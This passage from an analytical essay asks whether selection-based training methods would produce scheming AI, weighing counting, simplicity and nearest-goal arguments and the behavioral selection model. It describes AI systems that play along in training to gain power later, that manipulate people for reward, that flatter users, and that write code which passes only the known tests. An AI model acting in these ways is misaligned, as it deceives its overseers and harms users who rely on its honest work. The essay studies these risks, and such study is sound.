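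For this argument to predict how training ends, the search must also stop at one of those first solutions, or fail to replace it. Guess and Check is designed to stop there. But it tries settings in random order, so the argument becomes a claim that most of the passing settings, by volume, have the wrong goal. Whether this is true can depend on the pass mark. In the worked example, P is the usual result with a pass mark of 1.05 but is impossible with 1.10.

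In a genetic algorithm, whether the argument holds depends on how long replacement takes. With 1,000 networks, a run of 10,000 generations would nearly always end with P, consistent with Yudkowsky's claim. If the networks already had a coin detector, and one mutation in 10,000 connected it to their steering, the same run would almost certainly end with T.

An evolution strategy (ES) can strengthen several tendencies at once, so there may be no clear first solution. It is still likely to learn a proxy early if that proxy is easy to strengthen, but an ES with normalized and fairly exact scores might correct the proxy sooner than ordinary gradient descent would.

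Yudkowsky's argument may fit selection-based training less well than its evolutionary example suggests. Carlsmith points out important differences between evolution and this kind of training. Evolution selects genomes, which build brains that then learn values, and for most of history humans had no concept of genetic fitness. For a closer comparison, he imagines selection acting directly on whole brains that already have the relevant concepts. This is very much like applying a genetic algorithm to a pretrained model.

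Carlsmith asks who would dominate if evolution continued for a very long time with technology frozen at its current level. It could be people who value genetic fitness itself, people who value something closely related (such as having as many children as possible), or people who pursue genetic fitness to gain power for their long-term values. He has no firm prediction. Human history is therefore better evidence about systems that cannot represent their training objective than about pretrained models, many of which probably can.

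### The nearest goal with maximum reward

Carlsmith's "nearest max-reward goal" argument starts when a system becomes aware of its training. By then, it knows enough to get the most reward it can, but its goal does not yet lead it to do so. Training will then make whatever change to its goal is easiest. The argument is that this change will produce a schemer, because so many goals could motivate scheming that one of them is probably close to the current goal.

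For example, an agent might want gold coins within the current episode, roughly the period over which training rewards it. Without that time limit, it would want gold coins at any point in the future, and it might then behave well in training so that it could collect more later.

A serious obstacle to gradient descent producing a schemer is that each tiny step has to raise the reward, but an agent only slightly more interested in the distant future may get none of the benefits of scheming. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection, although he does not rule out a gradual route in a space with so many dimensions.

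A genetic algorithm can avoid this obstacle if a single mutation can change the goal all at once. It still searches near the current network, so nearness still matters. In that case, the argument fits a genetic algorithm with moderate mutations better than it fits gradient descent. With very small mutations, the algorithm approximately follows the gradient and the obstacle returns. Guess and Check has no current goal, so no goal is "nearest".

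In a large network, an ES is unlikely to cross a gap in the reward that is much wider than its noise size. It is unknown whether a change from one goal to another fits within that distance.

Even if the search can reach a schemer, other goals may be closer, because training has already pushed the system toward what it rewards. An agent that wants round gold objects, for example, might need only a small correction to want gold coins. Carlsmith compares the competition between goals to looking for the nearest restaurant in an area with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones. Without further information, the nearest is probably Chinese. But if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighborhood, their number matters much less.

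Suppose that in a genetic algorithm, 100 scheming goals and 10 other goals would all earn the maximum reward, and a mutation is equally likely to produce any of them. A scheming goal then comes first in about 91% of runs. If every scheming goal also requires a longer time horizon, and only one in 100 of the mutations toward scheming goals would supply it, that falls to about 9%.

The system may also have no single goal that a mutation could change. Carlsmith thinks schemers are harder to reach if the system is a tangle of habits and impulses directed at the current episode, because training would have to redirect the whole tangle. This would be even harder for a genetic algorithm, as with the duplicated modules in the earlier thought experiment.

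### What counting arguments count

All four arguments seem more convincing if there are many more wrong goals than right ones. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the step from "more possible systems scheme" to "training will probably produce a schemer". They show that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that fits those 992 could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others, so nearly all such functions are useless on new problems. Counting the functions would therefore suggest that trained networks can't generalize, but they do. Belrose and Pope attribute the mistaken prediction to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility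 when there is no known reason to favor any. They estimate the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Hubinger replied that his argument concerns parameter settings or algorithms, not functions. Many more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting settings can correctly predict that networks generalize. He also said that nobody understands the parameter space well enough to do this count for goals.

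Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that counting and simplicity are two versions of the same argument. On this view, a program that leaves its goal blank is shorter than one that specifies "helpfulness". Whatever random data fills the blank becomes the goal, and most possible fillings are not "helpfulness". A skeptic answered that it isn't clear what counting adds once simplicity determines the weights.

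The odds of scheming depend on whether we count goals or compare their volumes. Suppose there is one aligned goal and 99 scheming goals. Counting goals gives odds of 99 to 1 in favor of scheming. In the rough model where each required weight cuts the volume by a factor of ten, suppose the aligned goal requires seven weights and each scheming goal requires four. If scheming also takes five weights' worth of additional reasoning, the total volumes are about equal. If every competent system needs that reasoning anyway, it doesn't affect the comparison, and the odds are 99,000 to 1 in favor of scheming.

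The dispute depends partly on the last assumption. The reply that equates counting with simplicity accepts that random networks are extremely unlikely to plan or deceive well. It assumes those abilities because it is about powerful systems. Someone who thinks training could produce a powerful system without the particular reasoning that scheming requires should still treat the need for that reasoning as making scheming less likely.

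*Counting arguments in AI safety* (May 2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is 1/3 if you choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the line.

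Selection-based training specifies how it draws candidates. For Guess and Check, a counting argument is valid if it uses the volume of parameter settings that pass. For a genetic algorithm, one has to count the mutations available from the current population and weight each by its chance of taking over the population. For an evolution strategy (ES), the number of distant solutions matters only if the slope leads toward them.

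In the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a critic argued that friendly goals would have a tiny share of almost any reasonable distribution over goals. The author replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes for an organism as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution can produce legs reliably. Selection can make a rare property common if that property improves the score, but it does not favor an aligned system over a schemer that scores equally well.

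Belrose and Pope also question whether goals can be counted. They think a trained system learns many habits that depend on context, and that people then describe the resulting behavior as pursuing a goal. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. The two descriptions predict the same behavior in the frog's normal environment, so natural selection does not favor one over the other.

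This is a good objection to arguments that assume the goal is a separate component, as Hubinger's division into three parts does. It is less effective against the problem of P and T, because as soon as the coin moves, one agent collects it and the other runs past it, whatever we call the cause.

Even an explicit internal objective may not control behavior in the obvious way. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest risk score. With enough plans, it might select one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It would be exploiting errors in the scoring rather than pursuing a world without lawsuits. The result depends on which plans the system generates as well as on how it scores them, just as the result of selection depends on which variants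 arise.

They also argue that the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Networks are biased toward functions that change gradually, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it sees a chance to escape. If this is right, it also applies to Guess and Check, at least in standard ReLU networks, because random weights already produce that bias.

### Motivations that get themselves selected

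The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, treats all training as selection on behavior. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes the unit of selection as a cognitive pattern, a part of a system's thinking that influences its actions. The model predicts which patterns will control a deployed system by identifying the ones that lead to actions in training that cause those same patterns to be selected.

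The follow-up describes three kinds of pattern that do well by this standard:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want to be selected because it will give them power to use for some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are collections of proxies that happen to work in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the known tests.

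At their best, all three behave identically in training, but they may act very differently afterward. A capable reward-seeker might find new ways to get reward, including by manipulating people. A kludge is less likely to carry out a competent plan in a situation unlike any in its training. Seeing a model cheat on tests is therefore not enough to tell which kind of motivation it has.

The model fits a genetic algorithm almost literally, but the algorithm copies whole networks, not individual patterns. A harmful pattern can therefore be copied because it is in the same network as a useful skill. In Guess and Check, too, a pattern only has to be part of a network that passes.

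Each method also selects for something slightly different. A genetic algorithm with frequent mutations favors networks that leave many working descendants, while an ES favors networks whose noisy copies score well on average. A fitness-seeker that gets excellent reward but stops working after small changes to its weights could therefore lose to a kludge that tolerates such changes, even if the kludge doesn't represent reward or anything else about training.

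If the three kinds are equally fit, the model does not predict which one training will produce. The outcome must then depend on something else, such as volume, the order in which mutations arise, or what pretraining has already supplied. P is a simple example of a kludge. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, P's only advantage over T is that it is easier to produce.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges a larger omission. A system may change its motivations by reflecting on them, and this reflection could be the main influence on them. Culture shaped many human motivations that selection in the ancestral environment does not explain, and AI systems that can remember and communicate over long periods might develop in a similar way. If so, the goal that selection favored or found first might not be the one that matters after deployment.

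### The premises compared

The table applies the main premises of the four arguments to each method. "Untested" means the premise could hold but nobody has measured it for goals.

| Premise | Guess and Check | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Path-dependent story:** early proxies shape later goals | fails | holds when good mutations are rare | untested |
| **Path-dependent story:** playing along protects the goal from change | fails | fails over long runs, except for elite copies | fails over long runs |
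| **Simplicity:** simple solutions are more likely | holds for behavior in standard networks | holds for some evolved shapes, untested for goals | untested |
| **Simplicity:** a deceptive objective is simpler overall | untested | untested | untested |
| **First adequate solution:** training ends with it | holds | holds if replacement takes longer than the run | untested |
| **First adequate solution:** it has the wrong goal | untested | untested | untested |
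| **Nearest goal:** the search starts from the current goal | fails | holds | holds |
| **Nearest goal:** the search can reach a schemer | holds if any setting that passes is a schemer, since random draws need no route | untested, but one mutation might be enough | untested |
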